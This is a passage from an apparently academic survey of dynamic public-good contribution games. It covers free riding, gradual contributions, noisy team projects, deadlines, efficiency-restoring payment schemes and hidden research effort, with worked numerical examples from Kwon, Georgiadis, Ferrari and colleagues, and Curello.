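The stock loses the same amount per unit of time whatever its level, so an extra unit raises it permanently. Without shocks, the agent therefore adds units until the marginal payoff, 0.3e^(−0.3θ), equals the interest cost rk = 1, which gives a threshold of θ = −4.01. With shocks, the threshold falls to −4.36, because a favorable shock may raise the stock and the agent cannot take a contribution back.

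Kwon compares the two-agent game with this single agent, not with a planner, who would maximise 2π minus the cost of contributions. The planner's problem is the same as that of a single agent whose contributions cost k/2 per unit. In Kwon's formula for the example, halving k raises the threshold by ln 2/0.3, or 2.31, so the efficient threshold is −2.05. For n agents, the efficient threshold is ln n/0.3 above the single agent's.

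### Why two agents contribute slowly

If one agent always topped up the stock whenever it reached −4.36, the other would never contribute. For both to contribute, each must be indifferent between topping up now and waiting.

Suppose the stock is at x, below θ, and an agent considers raising it to θ now or a moment later. Waiting costs the agent π(θ) − π(x) per unit of time in lost payoff. It saves rk(θ − x) in interest on the money not yet spent. It also saves ku, where u is the rate at which the other agent contributes in the meantime. Decay and shocks don't affect the comparison, because the agent would make up for them at the same unit cost either way. The agent is therefore indifferent if

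ku = π(θ) − π(x) − rk(θ − x).

In the symmetric equilibrium, both agents contribute at this rate below θ and nothing above it. Each agent's rate is zero at a stock of −4.36, 0.14 at −5, 0.71 at −6 and 1.83 at −7. Their combined contributions offset the average decay only when the stock falls to −5.71.

This is a war of attrition with a divisible contribution. Each agent contributes at a rate that keeps the other willing to wait, instead of conceding at a random date. If one agent contributed faster, the other would stop and wait, and if it contributed more slowly, the other would top up the stock at once.

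As in the war of attrition, each agent's payoff is exactly what it would be if the other agent did not exist, because topping up the stock alone is always one of the agent's best responses. The other agent's contributions reduce how much it spends, but the loss from a lower stock exactly offsets that saving.

The next table compares three outcomes. The gain is the group's discounted payoff minus its discounted payoff if nobody ever contributed. The percentages are the same for any starting stock of −2.05 or higher.

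| | Lowest stock | Long-run average stock | Share of the efficient gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | −2.05 | −1.55 | 100% |
| One agent tops up, the other gives nothing | −4.36 | −3.86 | 63% |
| Both contribute gradually | No lower limit | −5.54 | 37% |

The group loses 37 per cent of the efficient gain because each agent ignores the other's benefit, and a further 27 per cent because the agents contribute gradually. In the gradual equilibrium, the stock is below −4.36 about 94 per cent of the time.

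In Kwon's extension of the equilibrium to n agents, each contributes 1/(n − 1) of the two-agent rate, because each now waits for n − 1 others. The group's total contribution at any stock level therefore falls as the group grows. With ten agents, contributions offset decay only at a stock of −6.22, although the efficient threshold has risen to 3.31.

### How shocks make free riding visible

In this model, an outsider cannot detect free riding from average spending. The stock loses one unit per unit of time at every level, so any group that maintains it must contribute at that rate in the long run. The planner, the single agent and the two gradual contributors therefore spend the same amount on average, but they maintain different stocks.

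The pattern of spending is no more informative without shocks. The planner would hold the stock at −1.70, a single agent would hold it at −4.01, and two gradual contributors would approach −5.69. In each case, an outsider would eventually see a constant stock and constant spending. To recognise the last case as free riding, the outsider would need to know the agents' costs and benefits well enough to calculate the efficient stock.

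With shocks, contributors who follow a threshold rule keep the stock from falling below a floor by spending in bursts whenever it reaches that level, and they spend nothing at other times. Gradual contributors spend at a rate that varies smoothly with the stock, and there is no floor. Kwon suggests looking for this pattern in generic advertising and in investment in public goods.

Shocks make the loss easier to see, but they do not increase it in the example. Without them, the gradual equilibrium would achieve only 20 per cent of the efficient gain instead of 37 per cent, and the single agent's rule 43 per cent instead of 63, again starting from a stock at or above the planner's threshold. When the stock declines steadily, self-interested agents start contributing 2.31 units of time later than the planner, a long delay at a discount rate of 1. With shocks, the stock sometimes falls quickly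 to the level at which these agents start.

### Agents with different costs

The gradual equilibrium requires both agents to start contributing at the same stock level. Suppose the second agent's unit cost is 0.95 instead of 1. Acting alone, that agent would top up the stock at −4.19, while the first would wait until it fell to −4.36. Between these levels, the second agent has no reason to wait for the first and would top up at once, as in the war of attrition with changing stakes.

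Kwon proves that no fully gradual equilibrium exists when the thresholds differ, provided that the agents' payoffs vary smoothly with the stock. He leaves open whether less regular equilibria exist. The smoothness condition may matter, because Décamps and colleagues found that unequal players in the indivisible game can still delay by randomising at isolated points.

Kwon constructs equilibria in which one agent eventually makes all the contributions. If the stock starts very low, both may contribute gradually at first. Once the stock rises far enough, one agent raises it to their own threshold and keeps it from falling below that level. When the two agents are nearly identical, the group gets about 63 per cent of the efficient gain in this equilibrium, compared with 37 per cent in the gradual one. Kwon concludes that differences between agents can improve efficiency and that a planner might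 encourage such differences.

These equilibria also exist when the agents are identical, so the argument for encouraging differences depends on which equilibrium identical agents would choose. Kwon expects them to choose the gradual one, because an agent who did all the contributing would consider that unfair. The agent who never contributes does gain 2.4 times as much. But the contributor gets the same payoff in both equilibria, so switching to the gradual one would only hurt the other agent.

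The agent with the higher cost may also end up making all the contributions. If the first agent's unit cost is 1, an equilibrium in which that agent does all the topping up exists as long as the second agent's unit cost is at least 0.54. An agent with a unit cost of 0.54 would keep the stock above −2.31 if acting alone. But if the first agent will step in at −4.36, part of any unit the second agent adds only replaces a later contribution by the first. An extra unit is therefore never worth more than 0.54 to the second agent, who contributes nothing even though the first agent's cost is almost twice as high.

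In *Investment in the common good*, Kim and Kwon (2022) found that delay can persist even when agents' costs differ, if every contribution also has a fixed cost, such as the expense of organising an advertising campaign. Agents then contribute in occasional large steps, and the question of who contributes next arises again each time the stock runs down.

In this equilibrium, the agent with the lower fixed cost invests with some probability as soon as the stock falls to a trigger level. If that agent does not invest, both wait, and each may invest at a random date. A higher stock is worth more to the higher-cost agent because the lower-cost agent may invest promptly when the stock runs down again. This raises the stock level at which the higher-cost agent is willing to invest, so both can be indifferent between investing and waiting over the same range of stocks. In a game with only one investment,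 there are no later rounds to close the gap between the levels at which the two agents are willing to invest.

The two agents' fixed costs cannot differ by much. In Kim and Kwon's numerical example, one agent has a fixed cost of 0.015, and the equilibrium exists only if the other's is at most 0.0173, which is 15 per cent higher. A typical contribution in this example raises the stock from 0.044 to 0.148 at a unit cost of 1, so the extra fixed cost is about 2 per cent of the total cost of contributing.

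Under a further condition, Kim and Kwon show that the group does better in an equilibrium where only the lower-cost agent invests. They therefore suggest subsidising the agents unequally, so that their costs differ enough to rule out the equilibrium with delay.

### Agents who commit to their contributions

Ferrari, Riedel and Steg (2018), in *Continuous-Time Public Good Contribution under Uncertainty*, studied a game in which neither uncertainty nor irreversibility changes the degree of free riding. Each of n agents starts with a fixed amount of wealth and divides it over time between private consumption and irreversible contributions to a public good. Prices vary randomly, and agents can adjust their spending as they learn about prices. The stock does not decay and is not hit by shocks.

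For identical agents with quite general preferences, Ferrari and colleagues prove that the planner spends more on the public good than the agents do in equilibrium if the private and public goods are complements or do not affect each other's marginal value. They could not prove that the planner's stock is higher at every date. To get a sharper result, they assume Cobb–Douglas utility, in which an agent who consumes x and enjoys a public stock C receives utility proportional to x^α × C^β.

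With this form, the planner spends a share β/(α + β) of the group's wealth on the public good. In equilibrium, static free riding lowers the share to β/(nα + β). The equilibrium stock is therefore

(α + β)/(nα + β)

times the efficient one at every date. The table applies this formula to agents who weight the two goods equally (α = β). The last column shows how much wealth an efficiently run group would need, relative to the actual group, to be equally well off.

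| Agents | Stock relative to the efficient stock | Wealth an efficient group would need |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 94% |
| 5 | 33% | 75% |
| 10 | 18% | 57% |

Ferrari and colleagues derive the formula for the case in which the price of private consumption fluctuates and the public good's price is constant apart from discounting. Larger fluctuations change when the group contributes, but in the same way for the planner and the self-interested agents. The shares of wealth stay the same, so volatility cancels out of the ratio. The ratio is also the same if agents can freely increase or decrease the public good. Ferrari and colleagues contrast the result with Wang and Ewald's finding that noise adds to free riding in the quadratic game.

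The main difference from Kwon's game is that Ferrari and colleagues' agents commit to their plans, as in the open-loop version of the Fershtman–Nitzan game, although the plans can respond to random events. They chose this assumption partly because it is hard to define a continuous-time game in which agents can make lump-sum contributions and also react to one another. They add that the assumption is reasonable if agents cannot observe each other's contributions.

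Under the same assumption, the two agents in Kwon's example would not need to contribute gradually. Each could commit to contributing half of every top-up at −4.36. If one withheld their half, the other's plan would not change, so the stock would be lower and the missing units would be worth at least what they cost. Neither agent would therefore gain by departing from the plan, and the group would get 63 per cent of the efficient gain. This arrangement fails if the agents respond to the stock instead, because either can withhold their half and let the other make up the difference.

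Kwon offers another explanation for why only some models produce gradual contributions. He suspects that gradualism arises only when agents add to a single shared stock. In his counterexample, two firms try to develop a technology that both will use. Each firm has its own level of research effort, which it can raise but not lower, and both firms raise theirs to the final level immediately. But Kwon checks this equilibrium by holding the rival's effort fixed, so the immediate jump may come from that assumption rather than from the separate effort levels.

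Commitment also explains why irreversibility has no effect on free riding in Ferrari and colleagues' worked case. In Battaglini and colleagues' game, a ban on withdrawals helps because it stops agents from responding to an extra unit by consuming it. Agents who have committed to their plans would not respond even without the ban.

However, uncertainty can still matter when agents commit. If Kwon's agents commit to sharing the top-ups, removing the shocks lowers their share of the efficient gain from 63 to 43 per cent. The gap between their threshold and the planner's is 2.31 with or without shocks, but the welfare loss depends on how soon the stock reaches each threshold. Ferrari and colleagues' result also requires Cobb–Douglas preferences, under which the planner and the agents spend fixed shares of their wealth on the public good, however volatile prices are.

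## A team project whose progress is noisy

*Projects and Team Dynamics* (Georgiadis, 2014) studies a team whose combined effort moves a project towards completion while random shocks push it forwards or backwards. The team is rewarded only at the end, as when developing a new drug, whereas the sellers in Kwon's game benefit from goodwill throughout and must replenish it indefinitely. Progress makes every team member work harder. In the linear equilibrium of the Fershtman–Nitzan game, by contrast, a larger stock makes everyone contribute less.

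### Why effort rises towards the end

Let q be the state of the project, which is complete when q reaches Q. The state q rises per unit of time by the sum of the n members' efforts plus a random shock with standard deviation σ. A member who works at rate a bears a cost c(a). Marginal cost starts at zero and rises with effort. Each member receives a prize of V on completion, and an unfinished project is worth nothing. Members see q but not each other's effort.

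Let J(q) be the value of the game to one member in a Markov equilibrium. That member works until marginal cost equals J′(q), the value of one more unit of progress. With identical members, J satisfies

rJ = −c(a) + naJ′ + (σ²/2)J″,

where the last term captures the effect of noise. Georgiadis proves that there is exactly one such equilibrium, that members work at least a little in every state, and that effort rises with q.

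Effort rises as the project nears completion because members work now but receive the prize only at the end. A unit of progress brings forward a prize whose present value is small when completion is far off and almost V when it is near. One member's work therefore encourages the others to work harder by moving the project closer to completion. Without discounting, members would have no reason to hurry, and their equilibrium effort would be zero.

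Different payoffs or cancellation rules can change this pattern. If the project also yields benefits before completion, and these grow with progress, effort may rise at first and then fall, because members near the end already enjoy much of what completion would bring. If a funder cancels the project once it falls too far behind, members may also work hard near the cancellation point, with effort lowest somewhere between that point and completion.

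### The project without noise

With noise, the equation for J has no closed-form solution. Without noise and with a quadratic effort cost of a²/2, it does, and Georgiadis and Powell (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Dynamic Provision of Public Goods*, use this case to introduce the model. Each member sets a = J′, so the equation becomes

rJ = (2n − 1)a²/2.

At completion J equals V, so the finishing effort is √(2rV/(2n − 1)). The planner maximises the group's total value S and sets a = S′, so rS = na²/2. At completion S equals nV, so the efficient finishing effort is √(2rV). Self-interested members' finishing effort is therefore 1/√(2n − 1) times the efficient level.

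Differentiating the two equations shows that effort rises by r/(2n − 1) for each unit of progress in equilibrium and by r/n under the planner. Equilibrium effort reaches zero at a distance of √(2(2n − 1)V/r) from the finish, and efficient effort at a distance of n√(2V/r). These distances are the lengths of the longest projects that the team and the planner would undertake, and the team's is √(2n − 1)/n times the planner's. With one member, the two rates are equal, and so are the two distances.

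The table uses V = 5 and r = 0.1, for which the efficient finishing effort is 1 whatever the size of the team.

| Members | Finishing effort | Longest project undertaken | Longest efficient project | Ratio of lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 10.0 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.58 | 17.3 | 20 | 87% |
| 5 | 0.33 | 30.0 | 50 | 60% |
| 10 | 0.23 | 43.6 | 100 | 44% |

How much welfare the team loses depends on the length of the project. The next table is for two members.

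| Work needed | Completion date in equilibrium | Efficient completion date | Share of efficient welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.1 | 2.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 12.9 | 6.9 | 71% |
| 15 | 30.2 | 13.9 | 29% |
| 18 | Never | 23.0 | 0% |

On short projects, the pair takes almost twice as long as is efficient but loses little of the surplus, since the prize is never far off, but on long projects the delay uses up most of it.

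A member working alone would undertake a project of at most 10 units, so projects between 10 and 17.3 units also have a Markov equilibrium in which each member expects the other to do nothing and neither ever works.

This team does better when its members can observe progress, the reverse of the result for the linear Fershtman–Nitzan game. If each member instead follows a fixed schedule until completion, whatever the other does, effort at completion is the same, but the longest project the pair undertakes shrinks from 17.3 to 11.5 units. A project of 10 units takes until date 20.1, and welfare drops from 71 to 38 per cent of the efficient level. Observation helps because extra work today then leads the other member to work harder, whereas under fixed schedules it only brings completion forward by the amount of that work.

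But this incentive distorts the timing of effort. The planner lets effort grow at the discount rate of 10 per cent per unit of time, which spreads the cost of effort evenly in present-value terms. The self-interested pair's effort grows at only 6.7 per cent, because each does more of their work early to motivate the other, which economists call front-loading.

### Choosing the size of the project

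So far the amount of work has been fixed. If the prize is instead proportional to the amount of work, and n identical members choose the project size that is best for them, the same formulas show that they choose (2n − 1)/n² of the efficient size, which is 75 per cent for two members and 19 per cent for ten. The members choose a smaller project because they know how slowly they will work.

*Collective Choice in Dynamic Public Good Provision* (Bowen, Georgiadis and Lambert, 2019) compares ways for members who differ to choose the project's size, including dictatorship, where one member decides, and unanimity. Georgiadis and Powell describe a different problem that arises when a manager sets the size. As the project advances, the manager is tempted to add to it, and the team anticipates this from the start.

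### Larger teams

A larger team gives each member a stronger reason to free ride. A member of an n-person team who skips some work today will have to do only 1/n of it later, because the whole team shares the remaining work. But a larger team also finishes sooner, so each member discounts the prize less and has more reason to work. Georgiadis calls these the free-riding effect and the encouragement effect.

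Georgiadis shows that members of a larger team work harder than members of a smaller one only while the project is sufficiently far from completion. Far from the end, members work little and their marginal cost of effort is low, so they gain little by shirking, while a larger team's faster progress brings the payoff much sooner. Near the end, the marginal cost of effort is high, so members gain more by shirking, and faster progress can save little time.

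In the noiseless example, a member of a five-person team works harder than a member of a two-person team when more than 11 units remain, and less hard when fewer remain. With 15 units left, a member of the pair works at rate 0.08 and a member of the larger team at 0.17. With 5 units left, the rates are 0.41 and 0.28. The larger team still makes faster progress at every distance, so comparing individual effort understates what it achieves.

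If each member receives V whatever the team's size, everyone gains from each added member, but if the team must divide a fixed prize, adding members eventually makes them worse off. With a prize of 10 to divide, a member does best working alone on a project of 5 units, with one partner on 10 units, two on 15 and four on 17. Georgiadis proves more generally that the best partnership size rises with the project's length, with or without noise.

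When members share a fixed prize, a larger team can also make slower total progress near the end. One person working for the whole prize of 10 finishes at a rate of 1.41, while two people splitting it finish at a combined rate of 1.15, and five at 1.05. A manager with a fixed budget might therefore want a large team early and a smaller one later. Georgiadis shows that retiring one of two members partway can benefit the manager if the project is short enough. On longer projects, the prospect of retirement reduces earlier effort too much for this to help.

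Studies of open-source software fit part of this account. Georgiadis cites findings that average contributions rise with the number of programmers, especially early in a project, and decline in its mature stages. But programmers have motives besides the prize, and those who join early may differ from those who join late.

### What noise does to effort

More noise raises effort when the project is far from completion and lowers it when the project is close. A distant project is worth so little to the members that they lose little from a setback, while a run of good luck could bring them close to finishing. Near the end, good luck can save only a little time, but a setback can cause a long delay.

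Noise also removes the sharp limit on how long a project can be before the team gives up. A pair facing 18 units of work would quit at once without noise, but when progress is noisy, members always do at least a little, since luck may bring the project into the range where serious work is worthwhile. Free riding is still worst on long projects.

### Why noise defeats punishment

When progress depends only on effort, a team can achieve efficiency if everyone works at the planner's rate while the project is exactly on schedule and returns to the equilibrium above as soon as it falls behind. Georgiadis (2017) proves this in *Deadlines and infrequent monitoring in the dynamic provision of public goods*, using the fact that the team detects any shirking almost immediately. That equilibrium excludes such strategies because Georgiadis and Powell require effort to vary smoothly with progress. They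 regard the efficient outcome as an artefact of assuming that progress is perfectly predictable.

When progress is noisy, a shortfall may be due to bad luck rather than shirking. Suppose the team checks progress at regular intervals, and everyone permanently cuts their effort if the project has advanced too little since the last check. Over an interval of length Δ, a member who withholds some effort lowers progress by an amount proportional to Δ, but luck moves it by about σ√Δ, which is much larger when the interval is short. The team can still deter shirking by punishing more readily, but then it often punishes members when all of them have done their work.

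For a rough calculation, let σ be 1, and suppose that a permanent cut in the team's effort lowers each member's payoff by ten times what they would gain by withholding one unit of effort for one unit of time. If the team checks once per unit of time, a rule just strict enough to deter small amounts of shirking produces about 0.05 false alarms per unit of time. The rate rises to 0.33 with a hundred checks per unit of time and to 2.7 with ten thousand. When members expect a false alarm to end cooperation that soon, they have little to lose by shirking, so the threat no longer deters them.

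Georgiadis conjectures that no symmetric equilibrium does better than the Markov equilibrium when members can respond continuously. He bases this on a related model by Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007), because a proof for the project game is difficult. The conjecture depends on effort being hidden. If members could see how hard each of them works, they could punish shirking and sustain the efficient outcome despite noisy progress.

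Noise does even more damage when nobody would contribute without the threat of punishment. In *Failure of gradualism under imperfect monitoring*, Guéron (2015) studies two players who make irreversible contributions to a public project and would each give nothing if the game lasted only one round. An arbitrarily small amount of smooth noise in what they observe rules out even gradual cooperation, so neither ever contributes.

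The instalment plan for a fixed goal suggests why so little noise is enough. The instalments shrink towards zero, so they eventually become small relative to the noise. Skipping one then barely changes what the other player sees, but saves the giver a net 30 per cent of the instalment. Neither player gives these late instalments, so neither has a reason to give the earlier ones. The team in Georgiadis's model avoids this collapse because its members find some effort worthwhile even without threats.

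Noise that only obscures who worked weakens incentives, but uncertainty about the project itself can strengthen them. If members don't know how promising their work is, they try to judge it from the results. Good results make everyone more optimistic, so each member has a reason to work harder to produce them. Cetemen, Hwang and Kaya (2020) studied a partnership with hidden effort in which uncertainty can raise effort in this way.

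### Deadlines and infrequent checks

A team that cannot punish shirking may still be able to set a deadline. In Georgiadis's noiseless model, members lose the prize if the team misses the deadline. A shorter deadline makes them work harder, unless it is so short that they would rather abandon the project.

When the pair has 10 units of work and a deadline of 6.9, the efficient completion date, each member's effort starts at 0.57 and ends at 0.90. The planner would have effort rise from 0.50 to 1.00. Georgiadis stresses that no deadline removes this front-loading as long as members can watch progress. In this example the front-loading has little effect on welfare, since the deadline raises welfare from 71 to 99.6 per cent of the efficient level.

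The rest of the loss disappears only if members cannot observe progress before the deadline. Extra work today then cannot motivate anybody, so each member spreads their effort as the planner would. Hiding progress works only with the deadline. If the pair could collect the prize as soon as the work was done, hiding progress would leave them with the fixed schedules described earlier and 38 per cent of the efficient welfare.

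Deadlines are hard to make credible, because a pair that has nearly finished at date 6.9 would rather extend the deadline than lose the prize. Georgiadis proposes letting the team collect its prize only at scheduled checks, with one at the efficient completion date and the next much later. A member who leaves work undone at the first check then has to wait for the second. In the example, the second check must come at date 12.5 or later, because otherwise a member gains by leaving part of the work until after the first check, when the other will do half of it.

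This solution still requires some commitment, because a pair that narrowly misses the first check would want to hold another the next day. It is most convincing where an outsider, such as a funder or a patent office, controls the timetable.

Additional checks before completion are harmful in this model. Members slack off before each check because they know the whole team will share the missing work, and their effort jumps by a factor of n immediately afterward. But checks have no benefit in the model, because members can always work out how far the project has come. Georgiadis acknowledges that with random progress, members would also learn from a check when to change their plans, and a team would have to weigh this benefit against the distortion in effort.

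Deadlines can also discourage communication. *Delay and Deadlines* (Campbell, Ederer and Spinnewijn, 2014) studies partners who each know privately whether their own work has succeeded. Unsuccessful partners free ride when the deadline is distant, and successful partners stop revealing their success when it is close so that the others keep working.

### Payments that restore efficiency

Cvitanić and Georgiadis (2016), in *Achieving Efficiency in Dynamic Contribution Games*, designed a payment scheme that makes each member face the planner's problem. While the project is under way, each member pays an amount equal to the other members' current effort costs plus a constant into a savings account that earns interest at rate r. On completion, each member receives the project's entire payoff minus another constant, funded by the prize money and the account.

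Each member now bears everyone's costs and receives everyone's benefits, so each chooses the efficient effort. The payments also remove the incentive to front-load effort, because a member who moves the project ahead still induces the others to work harder but must then pay for their extra effort.

For the pair with 10 units of work, the project pays 10 in total. Each member pays into the account at a rate that rises from 0.25 at the start to 0.63 at completion. The account then holds 7.5, which together with the project's payoff gives each member 8.75. Net of effort and payments, each member's discounted payoff is 1.25, exactly what the planner would achieve.

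The scheme requires each member to have cash at the outset. The amount is 1.88 in the example, and in general it rises with the size of the team. The members must also sometimes destroy money. If they could always divide the whole account, a member could shirk, let the account grow and collect a larger sum later. Cvitanić and Georgiadis prove that no scheme of this kind that always pays out everything can be efficient. They therefore cap each member's reward, at 8.75 in the example, and discard any surplus. A surplus arises only if the project finishes late, but the members must commit in advance not to share it.

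Cvitanić and Georgiadis also adapt the scheme to noisy progress by making the payments depend on the date as well as the state of the project. The final reward falls the later the project finishes, which discourages shirking, and members pay more while they are ahead of the expected schedule, which discourages front-loading. The scheme remains efficient, but its budget balances only on average. After a run of bad luck, the account may not cover the promised rewards, so the team needs an outsider to make up the difference.

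## Hidden effort and contributions that arrive at random

In Georgiadis's team project, random shocks constantly push progress up or down, but research often goes through long stretches without progress before an improvement of unpredictable size. Curello studied a group that improves a shared technology in this way and whose members can't see each other's effort. The game has only one strongly symmetric equilibrium, in which effort depends on the past only through the current stock. In every equilibrium, symmetric or not, effort stops no later than it would for an agent working alone.

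### Improving a technology or using it

The stock x is the quality of a technology that n identical agents share. An agent who exerts effort a, between 0 and 1, produces improvements at arrival rate λa. Each improvement permanently raises x by a random amount z with mean μ. All agents see when an improvement arrives, how large it is and who made it, but they do not see one another's effort.

Each agent receives a flow payoff of b(x) − c(a, x), where b is the benefit of the technology and c is the cost of effort. The marginal cost of effort rises with x because time spent improving the technology can't be spent using it. In the simplest case, the benefit is x and the cost is ax, so an agent who spends a quarter of their time on research earns three quarters of x.

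Curello has in mind firms that refine a product together, charities that draw on the same pool of knowledge, and colleagues who learn from one another how to do their jobs. Hidden effort is a familiar problem in such groups. Curello cites Geroski's (1995) observation that firms in a research venture may invest less than they promised or send their less talented researchers.

Setting the discount rate to 1 only fixes the unit of time. Halving the rate would have the same effect as doubling λ, so a high λ can represent either a productive group or a patient one.

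### The missing factor n

Let G(x) be the average gain in an agent's payoff from the next improvement, or E[v(x + z)] − v(x), where v(x) is the agent's discounted payoff at stock x. The planner maximises the average payoff, which satisfies

v(x) = max over a of { b(x) − c(a, x) + nλa × G(x) }.

In a symmetric Markov equilibrium where the others work at α(x), an agent solves

v(x) = max over a of { b(x) − c(a, x) + λ[a + (n − 1)α(x)] × G(x) },

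and the best choice of a must itself be α(x).

Unless effort is at one of its limits, the planner sets marginal cost equal to nλG(x), while a self-interested agent sets it equal to λG(x). The missing factor n reflects static free riding. The gain G(x) also differs between the two problems, because each agent in equilibrium knows that an improvement will lead the others to work less.

The planner lowers effort as the stock grows, because further improvements add no more to the benefit than earlier ones did and the time they require becomes more valuable. Equilibrium effort also falls with the stock, and Curello proves that it never exceeds the efficient level.

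This pattern fits historical accounts that Curello cites, in which firms share discoveries while a technology is young and turn to private research once the industry is profitable. But an efficient group would also slow down as its technology matured, so the decline alone is not evidence of free riding.

### One, two and ten agents

The worked example uses the simplest payoffs, an arrival rate of λ = 2 at full effort, and improvements whose sizes follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so most improvements are small and a few are large.

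An agent working alone produces two improvements per unit of time on average. Each adds 1 to the payoff forever, which is worth 1 at a discount rate of 1. Full-time research therefore yields 2 per unit of time, but the agent forgoes the x it would get from using the stock, so it stops when x reaches 2. A planner counts the benefit of each improvement to all n agents and would have everyone work full time until the stock reaches 2n, which is 4 for two agents and 20 for ten.

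Solving the planner's equation below that level gives an efficient payoff per agent of

v(x) = 2n × e^((x − 2n)/(1 + 2n)).

At a stock of 1, this is 4e^(−0.6), or 2.20, for two agents and 20e^(−19/21), or 8.09, for ten.

In equilibrium, agents work full time only at low stocks. Above that range, they divide their time between research and use, so they must be indifferent between the two. Full-time research yields 2G(x) and costs x, which requires G(x) = x/2. Let g(x) be the average payoff just after the next improvement. With exponential sizes, the slope of g at any stock equals g(x) − v(x), which is G(x). The slope is therefore x/2. At a stock of 2, the next improvement takes the stock to 3 on average and nobody works afterward, so g(2) = 3. Together these give

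g(x) = 2 + x²/4 and v(x) = g(x) − x/2.

At a stock of 1, the average payoff after the next improvement is 2.25 and the payoff now is 1.75. Neither number depends on group size.

Agents are indifferent about doing research at this stock, so an agent who does none until the next improvement arrives also gets 1.75. Their own use of the technology provides 1, so the others' research must provide the remaining 0.75. One unit of effort by others yields 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the others must work at a combined rate of 0.75. This is the effort of the one partner when there are two agents, and is split among nine partners at about 0.083 each when there are ten.

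| At a stock of 1 | One agent | Two agents | Ten agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent's effort in equilibrium | 1 | 0.75 | 0.083 |
| Total effort in equilibrium | 1 | 1.5 | 0.83 |
| Efficient total effort | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Payoff per agent in equilibrium | 1.43 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Efficient payoff per agent | 1.43 | 2.20 | 8.09 |

Ten agents together do less research than one agent would do alone. Each is still better off than the lone agent, because it spends most of its time using a technology that others occasionally improve. But ten agents obtain only 22 per cent of the efficient payoff, compared with 80 per cent for two agents.

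The next table gives total equilibrium effort at other stocks. Efficient total effort is 2 for the pair and 10 for the larger group throughout.

| Stock | One agent | Two agents | Ten agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2.92 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.83 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| 1.9 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The pair works full time until the stock reaches 0.88, and the group of ten only until it reaches 0.19. Research almost stops in both groups when the stock is just below 2. At a stock of 1.9, the average wait for the next improvement is half a unit of time for a single agent, 9 units for the pair and 16 for the group of ten.

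The final stock averages 3 whether there are one, two or ten agents. Some improvement eventually carries the stock past 2, and with exponentially distributed improvement sizes, it overshoots by 1 on average. The efficient final stock averages 5 for two agents and 21 for ten.

The loss comes partly from stopping too soon and partly from working too slowly. If two agents worked full time until the stock passed 2 and then stopped, each agent's payoff at a stock of 1 would be 1.96. Stopping too soon lowers each payoff by 0.23, and slow work lowers it by a further 0.21. With ten agents the corresponding payoff is 2.72, so stopping too soon lowers each payoff by 5.37 and slow work by 0.97. In larger groups, most of the loss comes from stopping too soon, which leaves some improvements unattempted.

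### Why effort stops at the single-agent level

The instalment plan for a fixed goal nearly completes a project that neither agent would begin alone. Curello shows that nothing similar is possible here. His result covers every public perfect equilibrium, in which agents condition their effort only on what everyone has seen, including equilibria where strategies depend on history or agents behave differently from one another. Letting agents also condition on their own past effort, or randomise, would not produce any other pattern of improvements.

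At very high stocks, even the planner could gain almost nothing from more research, and no agent would find it worthwhile. Every equilibrium therefore has a highest stock at which anybody still works. When the stock is just below that level, the next improvement will almost certainly carry it past, and all research will then end. An agent who makes that improvement gets its direct benefit but no further work from the others. A lone agent would get the same, so nobody works unless a lone agent would.

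Two agents in the example might agree to continue to the efficient stopping point of 4. At a stock of 3.9, however, the next improvement has a 90 per cent chance of taking them past 4, so the partner has almost no future research left to withhold if an agent shirks. Full-time research at that stock costs an agent 3.9 per unit of time and yields that agent only about 2. Neither agent works at 3.9, so the effective stopping point is lower than 4. The same reasoning applies just below each new stopping point until the stopping point reaches 2, where research is worth its cost to an agent who expects no help.

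This logic doesn't apply to instalments, because agents can make each one smaller than the last, so there is always another to come. Researchers, by contrast, can't choose the size of their next improvement. It may be tiny, but they can't count on that.

### Why a symmetric group cannot punish

The same backward reasoning explains why the strongly symmetric equilibrium is unique. In the example, research ends once the stock reaches 2, so everybody's payoff is then fixed. At lower stocks, agents could in principle punish one another by working less after a long period without a contribution. This punishment would be crude, since it would often follow bad luck rather than low effort, but similar punishments support cooperation in some other games with imperfect monitoring.

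It fails here because an improvement ends the punishment, which makes research more attractive. Suppose two agents are at a stock of 1 and payoffs after the next improvement are already fixed, at 2.25 on average. They try to punish a period without improvements by moving to a continuation worth 1.6 each instead of 1.75. An improvement would now raise an agent's payoff by 0.65 instead of 0.5. Full-time research therefore yields 1.3 and still costs 1, so both agents work as hard as they can.

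When both agents work full time, improvements arrive at rate 4 and bring each agent an expected gain of 2.6 per unit of time. A payoff as low as 1.6 is then possible only if the agents expect it to keep falling until an improvement arrives, at first by about 1 per unit of time. Without an improvement, the payoff would drop below 1 within 0.3 units of time. But any agent can secure a payoff of 1 by using the technology, so such a punishment is not credible.

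Rewards fail in the opposite way. If the agents expected a payoff of 1.9, an improvement would be worth only 0.35 to each, and neither would do any research. Their expected payoff would then have to keep rising without any improvement arriving, until it exceeded the most the planner could achieve. Only a payoff of 1.75 can be sustained, and it requires an effort of 0.75 from each agent.

Curello compares the highest and lowest payoffs that strongly symmetric equilibria could give at each stock, because improvements can be arbitrarily small, which rules out working back one improvement at a time. The gap between these payoffs cannot exceed the average gap after the next improvement. The gap is zero at very high stocks, so it is zero at every stock. Curello therefore proves that the equilibrium is Markov, whereas many of the earlier models assume Markov strategies.

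### What the agents would have to see

If the two agents could see each other's effort and react almost at once, they could come very close to the efficient plan. Each would work full time until the stock reached 4, knowing that any shirking would end all research. At a stock of 2.5, the efficient plan is worth 2.96 to each agent and an immediate end to research is worth 2.5, so an agent who shirked for a moment would save very little effort and lose 0.46. The threat is credible because neither agent wants to do research alone when the stock is above 2.

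*Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (Hörner, Klein and Rady, 2019) finds this kind of cooperation in a related setting. Players choose repeatedly between a safe activity and a risky one of unknown quality, and they learn from each other's results. They also see each other's actions, and if one player stops experimenting, the others stop permanently. If results fluctuate continuously, strongly symmetric equilibria come arbitrarily close to efficiency as the time between decisions shrinks.

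If news instead comes in jumps, the threat may be weaker. A large piece of good news can make the players so optimistic that they want to continue even if someone has shirked. When good news resolves all uncertainty, players can no longer punish shirking after it arrives. Hörner and colleagues still find full efficiency when each jump reveals little, and partial gains over the Markov equilibria when jumps reveal more but not everything.

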